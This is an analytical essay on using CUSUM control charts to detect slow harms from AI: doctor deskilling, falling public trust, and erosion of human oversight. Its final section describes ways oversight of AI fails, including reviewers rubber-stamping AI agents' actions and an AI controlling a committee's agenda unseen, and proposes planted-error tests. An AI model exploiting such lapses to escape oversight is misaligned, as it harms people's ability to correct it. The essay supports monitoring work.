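The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had 28 years of experience on average, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648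 after (22.4%). The fall of "about 6%" cited in the International AI Safety Report is six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate.

The later readings exist only because the centres were in a trial that switched the AI off on randomly chosen days. A hospital that used AI every day would have had no unassisted examinations to chart.

A CUSUM tuned to this fall adds 0.08 for each examination that finds no adenoma and subtracts 0.24 for each one that finds any. After the fall, each examination carries on average

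D = 0.224 × ln(0.224/0.284) + 0.776 × ln(0.776/0.716) ≈ 0.0093

units of information. For one false alarm per 10,000 examinations, the delay law gives ln(10,000)/0.0093, or about 1,000 examinations. As with other small shifts, that is much too high. *Sequential change-point detection* puts the interval between false alarms at roughly a constant times e to the power of the limit. Here the constant is about 110, so a limit of about 4.5 is enough. The average delay is then about 390 examinations.

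The next table converts this into time, using the numbers of unassisted examinations in the study's second period.

| Who is on the chart | Unassisted examinations per month | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| All four centres | 216 | 2 months |
| An average centre | 54 | 7 months |
| The centre with the fewest | 37 | 11 months |
| An average doctor | 11 | almost 3 years |

On the study's own data, a chart for all four centres would have signalled before the end. The scores of the 648 later examinations add up to 6.1, so the CUSUM would have passed 4.5 whatever order the results came in. But nobody would have known in advance to tune the chart to a six-point fall. If the real fall was only 1.6 points, a chart tuned to that would need about 2,100 examinations on average to signal.

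The baseline is also uncertain, with a standard error of 1.6 points from 795 examinations. If the true rate before AI was 26.8% instead of 28.4%, false alarms would occur about once every 2,700 examinations instead of every 10,000. The average doctor had only 42 examinations in the first period, so the standard error for a single doctor is seven points, more than the whole fall. A chart for each doctor would therefore need a year or two of earlier records to be useful.

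### Did the doctors lose skill?

A signal would have shown that detection had fallen, but the fall could have had several causes. During the same months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, even though AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points in earlier randomised trials. Either the doctors had become worse even with AI's help, or something else had changed.

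One possible explanation for the fall in adenoma detection is a change in the patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Age matters, since doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred, so the adjustment may have missed some differences.

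Workload is another possible explanation. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have spent less time inspecting the bowel. The study has no record of inspection times. Chance may also have contributed, because the centre with the highest original rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also advised caution about blaming AI alone.

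Pedersen and colleagues' trial found no lasting loss of skill. Its six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a meaningful decline. The Polish study, by contrast, included smaller adenomas.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, a chart would need readings from people who currently use AI, because a test given months after they stopped could miss the effect.

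Other evidence is thin. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection didn't decline, though doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) followed six doctors and found that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after AI use only in the Polish study. The evidence is enough to justify monitoring, but not to assume that the decline is real or general.

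### National assessments

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, avoids some of these problems because students take it under supervision and its designers repeat some questions to keep scores comparable. But it has taken place only about every three years, and the interval is now lengthening to four. The standard CUSUM takes 38 readings to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, so detection would take 114 years at the old interval and 152 at the new one.

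Those figures make PISA look less sensitive than it is. They express the shift relative to the error in a country's average score, which is small because each country tests thousands of students. Suppose that error has a standard deviation of three points, on a scale where individual students differ by about 100. A shift of half a standard deviation is then only 1.5 points, which hardly matters. A fall of nine points would be three standard deviations, and a plain threshold rule would detect it in two readings on average, or six to eight years.

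That is still slow if a new technology changes how people work within two or three years. PISA also doesn't measure skills that people learn as adults, such as reading a scan or checking a legal contract.

### Testing a rotating sample

A workable skill chart could use a short test, taken without AI by a different random sample of people each month. Schafer, Coverdale and colleagues, in *Quality Control Charts*, point out that charting test scores requires first deciding how often to sample, how many people to include and where to set the control limits. For a skill chart, the cost depends mostly on the sample size.

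Suppose individual scores on a one-hour test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the office wants to detect a one-point fall. The delays below are for the standard CUSUM, which gives a false alarm about once every 465 months.

| People tested per month | Standard deviation of the monthly average | Shift (δ) | Average delay | Testing time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 points | 0.5 | 38 months | 300 hours |
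| 100 | 1 point | 1 | 10 months | 1,200 hours |
| 400 | 0.5 points | 2 | 4 months | 4,800 hours |

Testing a hundred people a month seems a reasonable compromise for a large profession. Testing 3,600 people in one round every three years would take the same number of hours and make a one-point fall obvious at the next round, but the average wait for that round would be 18 months. Monthly testing detects the fall nearly twice as fast and also shows roughly when it began.

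The sample should rotate because people improve with practice. If the same doctors took a test every month, they might keep a skill that their colleagues were losing, and the chart would not show the decline. The sample should also be random, since volunteers are probably more confident than average. The office would need a large stock of questions, with some kept secret and reused for years so that it could tell a harder test from a weaker group.

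For medical skills, the alternative is to switch AI off for some real patients, as the Polish centres did. If 20 centres that each do 800 colonoscopies a year did a tenth of them without AI, they would have 1,600 unassisted examinations a year, enough to detect a six-point fall in about three months. But doctors would miss adenomas in about 45 to 130 of those patients a year that they would have found with AI. This estimate assumes that AI raises the share of patients in whom doctors find adenomas by between 2.9 percentage points, as in the Polish study, and 8.1 points, as in the earlier trials.

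Testing doctors on recorded examinations would avoid that harm, and every doctor could see cases of the same difficulty. But recordings can't test how well a doctor handles the camera, and doctors who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than they usually do at work. A small number of unassisted examinations on real patients could show whether the test scores still match performance at work.

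## Charting public trust

Pollsters have asked Americans the same question about trust in government since 1958, so a chart of trust can draw on a much longer record than a chart of skill. In *Is trust in government really declining?*, Rauh (2020) applied Wald's sequential test, the forerunner of the CUSUM, to data from 15 European countries from 2003 to 2015 and from the United States from 1958 to 2018. Rauh found a decline only in Greece, Spain and the US.

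### Thirteen readings per country

Each European country has one reading a year, the share of people who trust their national government. Rauh compares these readings with the country's average over the same 13 years and calculates log-likelihood ratios. The limits are ±2.944, the natural logarithm of 19, so a decision requires the readings to be at least 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. A result below the lower limit means that trust is declining, a result above the upper limit means that it isn't, and anything in between is undecided.

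Rauh makes decline the null hypothesis because most of the literature assumes it. This choice doesn't change the limits, since both error rates are 5%, but it affects how the results should be interpreted. The test was undecided for 11 of the 15 countries. Rauh concludes that trust in most countries "has not declined but simply fluctuated", but an undecided test can't show that, because it doesn't reject the null hypothesis of decline.

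The reference level is a bigger problem. Deviations from an average always add up to zero over the years that went into the average. If Rauh had used the CUSUM score for a fall, −z − k, without restarting the sum, every country's total after 13 years would have been −13k, however much trust had risen or fallen. Rauh's totals differ between countries, so Rauh must have calculated them differently, but the paper doesn't state which levels of trust the two hypotheses represent.

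Some of the results look wrong. In France trust fell from 30% in 2003 to 19% in 2015, but Rauh reports significant evidence that it did not decline. The French statistic is 11,159, while those for the undecided countries all lie between −0.5 and 2.5. Thirteen polls can't plausibly provide that much evidence. The caption of the French chart also reads "Significant decline", which contradicts the text.

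A straight line fitted to the same readings gives a more believable answer. French trust fell by 0.7 points a year, but the standard error is as large as 0.5 because trust jumped to 39% in 2007 and 37% in 2012, both presidential election years. France should therefore be classed as "undecided". But in Italy and Portugal, which Rauh leaves undecided, trust fell by 1.5 and 1.8 points a year, both more than four standard errors. That calculation treats the years as independent, so it overstates the certainty somewhat.

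The choice of end date can greatly change the result, as in Greece, where trust fell from 47% in 2003 to 7% in 2012, then recovered to 37% by 2015. An analyst who stopped in 2012 would have reported a collapse, while one who compared only 2003 and 2015 would have reported a moderate fall.

### Which institution, and which years

Much more data is available than Rauh used. Between 1958 and 2019, 50 survey projects measured trust in political institutions in 143 countries, and 3,377 of their national surveys can be combined. In the democracies among them, trust in parliament fell by about 0.29 percentage points a year from 1990 to 2019, or 8.4 points in total, and trust in government fell by 7.3 points. Trust in political parties also fell, mostly in the 1990s. Over the same period, trust in the police rose by about 12.5 points and trust in the civil service by about 5, while trust in the courts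 showed no clear trend.

These totals are uncertain. A different statistical method also shows a fall in trust in parliament, but of 18 points. Even so, the institutions differ enough that a chart of trust in parliament would signal a fall and a chart of trust in the police would signal a rise. An index that averaged parliament, government, the police and the civil service would have risen by only half a point in 29 years, so an office that charted only the index would have missed these changes.

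Good evidence also supports the older view that trust goes up and down without a trend. Van de Walle, Van Roosbroek and Bouckaert (2008), in *Trust in the public sector*, reviewed surveys from the OECD's mostly rich member countries. Among places with more than one reading, confidence in the civil service had fallen in ten, risen in seven and hardly changed in ten. Satisfaction with democracy mostly fluctuated, and in Denmark it had climbed to more than 90%. One apparent drop, in Germany in the early 1990s, came mainly from adding East Germans to the sample.

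They also object to using the 1960s as the baseline for the US. Trust may have been unusually high then, since only 15% to 20% of Americans in Gallup polls from the late 1940s thought Congress was doing a good job. Some of the best-known books about falling trust appeared when trust was unusually low, which is the same selection effect as with the hospital alerts.

Their data stop in the mid-2000s, before the financial crisis. Trust in parliament dropped sharply in much of southern Europe after the crisis. They also looked closely at the civil service, where the later surveys don't show a decline either. So the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

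Even in the larger collection of surveys, most individual democracies show no clear trend in trust in parliament, while trust fell in about 36 and rose in six. But a slow decline in a single country would often go undetected. If yearly trust has a standard deviation of 5.6 points, as it did in the US in the 1970s and 1980s, a fall of 0.29 points a year is a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per reading. The CUSUM from the section on drift, with k = 0.25 and h = 8, takes about 21 yearly readings on average to signal a drift of that size. Many countries don't have 21 comparable readings, so a finding of no clear trend often means there was too little data to detect one.

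### A CUSUM on American trust

Rauh's paper lists US trust for almost every year since 1974, which is enough for a worked example. The 14 readings from 1974 to 1990 have an average of 36.8% and a standard deviation of 5.6 points. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a CUSUM for falls that starts in 1991 gives:

| Year | Trust | Standard deviations below baseline | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 43% | −1.1 | 0 |
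| 1992 | 25% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 1993 | 25% | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 1994 | 21% | 2.8 | **5.6** |

The CUSUM chart signals in 1994. Trust first falls below a threshold three standard deviations under the baseline (about 20%) in 2011, when it reaches 19%, 17 years after the CUSUM signal. If the office had reset the total after the first signal, the chart would have signalled again in 2009, two years before the threshold rule.

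The result depends heavily on the baseline, as the next table shows. Each chart starts right after its baseline period and uses the same k and h.

| Baseline | Average | Standard deviation | CUSUM signals a fall | Trust first below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1972 | 64.0% | 9.8 | 1977 | 1977 |
| 1974–1990 | 36.8% | 5.6 | 1994 | 2011 |
| 1992–2000 | 28.2% | 5.9 | 2015 | not by 2018 |

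Rauh's test is just as sensitive to the choice of baseline. From about 2007, US trust was significantly lower than in 1970–1990, but it was never significantly lower than in 1992–2000. Compared with the average for the whole period from 1958, it was significantly lower only in 2018. These results can all be correct because each uses a different baseline. But someone who picks the baseline after seeing the data can choose the result, and the 1974–1990 baseline was also chosen with hindsight.

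The 17-year lead is also weaker evidence for the CUSUM than it looks, because successive baseline readings have a correlation of about 0.69, as trust fell to 29% in 1978 and then rose to 45% in 1984. Autocorrelation this strong makes false alarms far more frequent than the chart's settings imply. It also makes the baseline average uncertain by about three points, although a baseline three points lower would delay the signal only until 1995.

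The usual correction is to chart forecast errors instead of the raw readings. The CUSUM then still signals in 1994, but the threshold rule signals in 1992, because trust had fallen 18 points in a year. The threshold rule was slow on the raw readings because the long swings of the 1970s and 1980s had widened its limits. The 1992 fall was a sudden drop from a temporary high around the Gulf War, so this comparison isn't really a test of detecting slow change.

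The series also has no readings for 1975, 1981, 1983 or 2016, and its yearly figures mix several pollsters. Rauh attributes the figures to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, but from 1974 they match yearly averages of the polls that Bell (2025) collected from six sources in *Public Trust in Government*. Bell lists no poll for 2018, the one year in which Rauh found trust significantly below its long-run average.

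Different pollsters can get very different results. In October 2008, two polls that Bell dates two days apart put trust at 17% and 31%. The yearly average can therefore move by several points because different pollsters ran polls that year, even if opinion hasn't changed.

Using only the National Election Studies removes this problem, but it also removes the signal. The nine readings from 1974 to 1990 average 34.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. A CUSUM with the same settings reaches only 1.8 in 1994 and has not signaled by 2012, the year of the last National Election Studies reading on Bell's list. The survey usually took place every two years, so it had only two readings during the low years from 1992 to 1995. This doesn't prove that the pooled signal was false, but an office relying on this survey alone would have missed the change.

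The fall wasn't permanent either. Trust was back at 39% in 2000 and averaged 49% in 2001, above the old baseline. The 2001 average combines very different poll results, from 31% in January to 60% in October, shortly after the September 11 attacks. Trust then fell again and has not been above 30% in any poll on Bell's list since 2008. It was 17% in September 2025. In October 2026, *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reported record lows on Gallup's separate questions about the government's handling of problems and about each of its three branches.

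### Adjusting for who governs

Overall trust can stay stable while trust within groups moves sharply in opposite directions. According to the polling centre AP-NORC (2026), the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. The presidency changed hands during that period. Bell finds that trust in government has likewise been higher among supporters of the president's party since the 1970s.

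This resembles case mix in hospitals, and an office could adjust for it by comparing years when the same party held the presidency. In February 2006, under a Republican president, 53% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats trusted the government. In September 2025, also under a Republican, the shares were 26% and 9%. Trust had roughly halved in both parties, so the fall doesn't merely reflect which party was in power. Pew Research Center ran both polls, but it conducted the first by telephone and the second online, which may account for some of the difference.

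An office could therefore keep one chart for supporters of the president's party and another for supporters of the opposition. Each chart would still need a long history, because a presidential term is only four years and trust often changes within it.

### Polls that bear on AI

Trust in the US government was already at 19% in 2011, more than a decade before AI chatbots became popular, so AI can't explain most of the decline. Survey questions about AI itself, or about whether people can tell what is true, would be more informative, but most of these series are short.

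The clearest example is a yearly Pew Research Center question about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share of US adults who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then 52%, 51%, 50% and 52% in the next four years. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, and it is visible without a control chart. The overall share has been flat since then, but concern among adults under 30 has kept rising. A CUSUM for that age group might be useful, though with yearly readings it would take years to signal a change.

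In February 2026, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability, a reversal of their earlier positions. A chart of this question would need the same adjustment for party as a chart of general trust.

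More frequent polls exist, but they are noisy. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that net favourability towards AI, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share, went from −9 to +1 between September and October 2026. With 1,000 respondents in each poll, the difference between two net figures has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points from sampling alone. Chance would produce a swing of ten points or more about once in 50 months. Charting the favourable share alone would show a smaller rise, from 42% to 46%, with about half the noise.

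Napolitan News Service (2026) asks 1,000 registered voters about trust in the federal government and is the nearest match to the monthly poll in the earlier examples. The share who trusted it all or most of the time was 24% in November 2025, rose to 29% by March 2026 and was back at 24% in May, with no reading for February. If sampling were the only noise, the standard deviation would be 1.4 points, and a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would detect a one-point fall in about 19 months. The real noise seems to be somewhat larger, and six readings are far too few for a baseline.

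AP-NORC asks a question that bears more directly on the worry that AI-generated material degrades the information people rely on. In 2026, 37% of adults said it was easy to know whether information is true, little changed since 2024. Over the same period, daily use of AI chatbots rose from 6% to 11%. Two readings can't rule out a slow decline, and people may also misjudge their ability to tell what is true. A monthly test in which people sort real reports from fabricated ones would measure that ability itself.

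### Whether falling trust is a harm

Unlike a fall in colonoscopy skill, which is bad for patients, a fall in trust may be a sensible response to worse government. Van de Walle and colleagues argue that some distrust is healthy because it helps keep governments accountable. If so, the right level of trust is below the maximum, and it may differ between countries. An office may therefore have reason to worry about a signal of rising trust, for example if people come to rely on AI systems that make frequent mistakes.

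Evidence that trust protects democracy is limited. Kołczyńska and Bürkner (2026, *Does political trust strengthen democracy?*) compared trust with later changes in the quality of democracy in 62 countries over about 30 years. They found a clear positive effect only in countries that were already highly democratic, and only over one or two years. In those countries, a one-standard-deviation rise in trust was followed two years later by a rise of 0.08 standard deviations in the democracy score. Moving from a basic electoral democracy to a liberal one takes more than one standard deviation on that score.

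The average may understate the danger of a steep fall in trust. In Brazil and Ecuador, large losses of trust came before democracy deteriorated. But in Croatia trust fell substantially while democracy improved, and in non-democracies high trust may help rulers stay in power. Kołczyńska and Bürkner treat their results as suggestive, since something else could have caused the changes in both trust and democracy.

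On this view, trust matters when it is warranted, so an office should chart trust next to a measure of how trustworthy the institution is. That measure shouldn't be another opinion poll. Axios' *89% of Americans say government corruption is widespread* (2026) reports a ten-point rise in that belief in one year. Part of the rise could reflect real corruption, but Democrats accounted for most of it, and losing the presidency may also have affected their answers. Audit findings, court rulings against agencies or the accuracy of official statistics would be more independent measures. For AI, the office could compare how often people accept a chatbot's answers with how often the answers are right.

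If trust falls while these measures hold steady, the office has reason to look at misinformation, party conflict or a change in the survey. If both fall, the institution needs fixing, and a campaign to restore trust would make things worse by persuading people to rely on an unreliable institution.

The office should also be careful how it announces a signal. Van de Walle and colleagues note that trust in Belgium began to fall in the early 1990s after a wide public debate about the gap between citizens and government. They suggest that distrust may have to become a political issue before it shows up in polls. If so, a well-publicised false alarm could help cause a real decline in trust.

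## Charting human control over AI

Trusting an AI system does little harm as long as people still check its work and can overrule it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose that ability without any single event alerting them.

The argument is that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them productive and willing to cooperate. If AI did most of the work and the taxes came from AI profits, that reason would weaken, even if elections continued. Each step towards that point could look sensible, because a firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't. Losing human control in one area also makes it harder to defend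 in the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money lobbying against rules that would slow them down.

All this assumes that AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, and that institutions don't adapt in time. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators to show whether this is happening. For the economy, they suggest AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI spends unsupervised. Their cultural indicators include the share of popular content that AI creates and how many people have close relationships with AI. For politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

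Among the economic measures, labour's share of GDP has the best baseline, having stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. But it would probably fall late, after AI had taken over much of the work. Most of the other indicators have no history. Kulveit and colleagues add that many of these systems have no external reference point for how well they serve people, so even a long series wouldn't show which level is healthy.

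### Counting who decides

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, takes a more mathematical approach. It uses social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

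In this model, people can lose agency in three ways. Organisations can remove them from decisions, AI systems can join the deciding group, or AI can control the agenda by choosing which options people see. The table applies the model to a committee that decides by majority vote. For agenda control, it treats the AI as a member with a veto over every option.

| Committee | Minimal coalition | Number of them | All human |
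|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | any 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Two people leave | any 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Two AI members join the original five | any 4 | 35 | 5 |
| AI picks the options, five people vote | the AI and any 3 people | 10 | 0 |

When two people leave, every coalition is still made up of humans, so an office that charted only the makeup of coalitions would miss the change. AI control of the agenda is the hardest change to notice, because the same five people vote as before and never learn what the AI left off it.

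In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be one AI system or a human dictator, so the office has to record who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions remain. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments and organisations track this over time, since no single change may look catastrophic. They also recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and checks on whether an organisation could still return decisions to people.

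Formal membership can mislead, because a committee whose members always vote as the AI recommends has the same coalitions as one that argues over every case. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests indicators closer to daily practice, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide and how many kinds of task an AI has authority over.

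Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, gives a simple formula for one such indicator:

A = 1 − (decisions made by automation alone)/(all decisions).

A decision counts as automated if nobody could meaningfully review, override or contest it. The system raises an alarm when A, the share of decisions that are not automated, falls below a fixed limit, which is 80% in an example about sorting emergency patients. Like other threshold rules, this one is slow to detect gradual decline. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 such decisions a day and A starts at 95%, then falls by half a percentage point a month. The alarm would sound after two and a half years. If the only noise is chance variation in the daily count, the CUSUM from the section on drift would signal after about a month. Basir also proposes a limit on how fast users' reliance may grow, but a slow rise would stay below that limit.

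### What companies have published

Anthropic's paper *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides one of the few measurements of how its AI model, Claude, affects people's own judgement. It analyses 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. An AI classifier rated each one for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as by confirming a delusion, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, compared with about one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions.

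These ratings concern potential, because a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending an AI-written message they regretted. *Who's in Charge?* treats these rates as lower bounds, since many people wouldn't come back to tell a chatbot about their regret.

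Anthropic also found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend comes from a different sample, conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, because the company keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Anthropic says it can't identify the cause. Its users, or the subset who give ratings, may have changed. As models improved, users may have complained less about simple failures, which would make the remaining conversations a larger share of the sample. Or people may have become more willing to bring personal problems to AI. A chart of this series would have signalled a rise but couldn't have distinguished between these explanations.

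A weekly chart based on random samples would be better. With 1.5 million conversations a week, severe distortion of beliefs would appear about 1,140 times, and chance would move that count by about 3%. A CUSUM could detect a lasting 3% rise in about ten weeks. At that sensitivity, the classifier would be the main concern. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and replacing the classifier with a newer model could easily move the rate by more than 3%. Anthropic would need to run every new classifier on a fixed set of conversations.

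A company that charted only user ratings could mistake a growing problem for an improvement, because users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs up than average.

Other figures describe how people supervise AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent for programmers. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every step, but says they may also set harder tasks, which would need more correction.

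These figures compare users by experience, so they don't show how supervision changed over calendar time. The trend by experience and the trend over time can move in opposite directions. If half of all sessions came from newcomers at 20% and half from veterans at 40%, the overall rate would be 30%. If new users then raised the newcomers' share to three-quarters, it would fall to 25%, although nobody had become more careful. This is a practical problem because Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

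One series tracks human intervention over time. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent seems to have improved and needed less help, though Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute in October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt. AI was already writing most of the company's production code. The 88% is a single reading, and it includes both changes that an engineer redesigned and changes where an engineer only pointed the AI in the right direction. A fall to 80% a year later could mean less human control or simply better tools for routine work.

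### Why overrides fall

Suppose AI makes an error in a share e of cases and reviewers catch a share c of those errors. If reviewers never override correct work, the override rate is e × c, and the share of all cases with an uncaught error is e × (1 − c). In the next table, the override rate starts at 8% and halves for three different reasons.

| What changed | Error rate (e) | Share caught (c) | Override rate | Errors that get through |
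|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| The AI improved | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| Reviewers stopped looking closely | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |
| An equal number of easy cases joined the old ones | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |

A chart of overrides would give the same signal whether reviewers stop looking, the AI improves, or easy cases are added. Yet six times as many errors get through when reviewers stop looking as when the AI improves. Adding easy cases lowers the average rate of undetected errors, but 2% of the original cases still contain an undetected error.

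These explanations are hard to tell apart in data on code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents for public software projects between January and July 2025. Among 400 people who had each done at least ten reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. When the reviews were ordered by each reviewer's experience, the last tenth had 22% fewer comments per review than the first.

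General leniency doesn't explain the rise, because approval of AI-written code also rose relative to human-written code in the same projects, from 7 percentage points lower in January to 10 points higher by June. The typical size of the AI's changes stayed flat, so the later ones weren't obviously simpler. Approval followed a reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence against a general improvement in the code.

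Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers looked less carefully after many uneventful approvals. Their main reason is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. I find this less convincing than they do, because code that is ready to approve needs fewer comments. The same pattern would appear if the code had improved or if reviewers had learned which tasks to give an agent. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

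Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined the same reviews and found that a straight line fitted the rise in approvals better than a sudden step. The wording of the comments gave no early warning of the rise. On average, the comments used as varied a vocabulary and referred to the code as specifically as before, and the one measure that tracked approvals changed only after approvals did.

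A separate CUSUM chart for each reviewer would have been too slow to help. If a reviewer's approval rate jumped from 28% to 42%, about the whole rise between the first and last tenth, a chart with one false alarm per 1,000 reviews would need about 60 reviews to signal the change. The median reviewer completed 17 reviews in the seven months.

The same ambiguity affects measures of how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that many proposed metrics don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, a programmer who has AI write all the code may be getting more of what they want. The post suggests also interviewing users and asking whether people can still predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more power in this sense than one who picks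 the best of several AI images.

The objection seems right about what adoption figures mean by themselves, but they are still useful as a measure of exposure, because a failing check matters more when a thousand decisions a day depend on it than when ten do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that a badly designed system can create an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility but can't prevent the harm. By that standard, the last column of the table is the one to chart, but this is difficult because nobody sees the errors that get through.

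### Planting known errors

An office can estimate that column by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. The LessWrong post proposes this to expose rubber-stamping. Airports already do it with threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them.

Anthropic has run a test of this kind on programmers. Claude Code used to ask for permission before many of its actions, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of those requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether users were checking the requests, since most concerned routine commands that deserved approval. The company then hired 1,053 testers and, in each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal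 rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not from following the same person as they got tired. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change. Still, these problems probably don't fully explain such a low catch rate.

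A control chart alone wouldn't have shown that a 13.6% catch rate was too low, since a steady rate would count as in control. The office therefore has to decide what catch rate it needs and measure deviations from that target.

If the target is for reviewers to catch 80% of planted errors, a CUSUM with one false alarm per 1,000 planted errors detects a fall to 70% after about 85 of them, and a fall to 40% after about 13. A team that reviews 1,000 cases a day could plant ten errors a day and detect the fall to 70% in about nine days. This would require ten extra reviews a day and a reliable way to remove the planted errors before they do damage. Anthropic prevented such damage by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving the changed text had no effect.

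When the catch rate is known, the override rate can be used to estimate the AI's error rate. If overrides fall to 4% and reviewers still catch 80% of planted errors, the estimated error rate is 0.04/0.8, or 5%. If reviewers catch only 40%, the error rate is still 10%, and overrides fell because reviewers are missing more errors. Detecting an influx of easy cases requires a third series that tracks case difficulty, much as hospitals record how ill their patients were.

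The calculation fails if people override the AI for reasons other than errors. Claude Code's users rejected 3% of requests, and dividing by 0.136 would give the absurd result that 22% of its commands were dangerous. Users presumably rejected most of these requests because they had changed their minds or wanted to do something differently. An office would have to ask reviewers why they overrode the AI and count only the overrides that corrected an error.

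Planted errors can also differ from real ones, because they are usually mistakes that someone thought of in advance, and a capable AI may make subtler ones. Laboratory studies of visual search find that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so frequent planting may make reviewers look more alert than they usually are. It is therefore safest to plant few errors, vary them, and repeat some over the years for comparison. If the catch rate falls, the office still has to find out whether the reviewers have become careless, are overworked, or have lost the skill because they no longer do the work themselves.

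A comment under the LessWrong post points out that even when a reviewer spots a problem, the organisation may respond slowly, or do nothing for fear of legal liability. The office could therefore keep tracking some planted errors after review and time how long it takes for somebody to act. Agenda control needs a different test, because the problem is an option missing from the AI's list. For a sample of decisions, someone could list the options without using AI, and the committee could say how often it would have chosen one that the AI left out.

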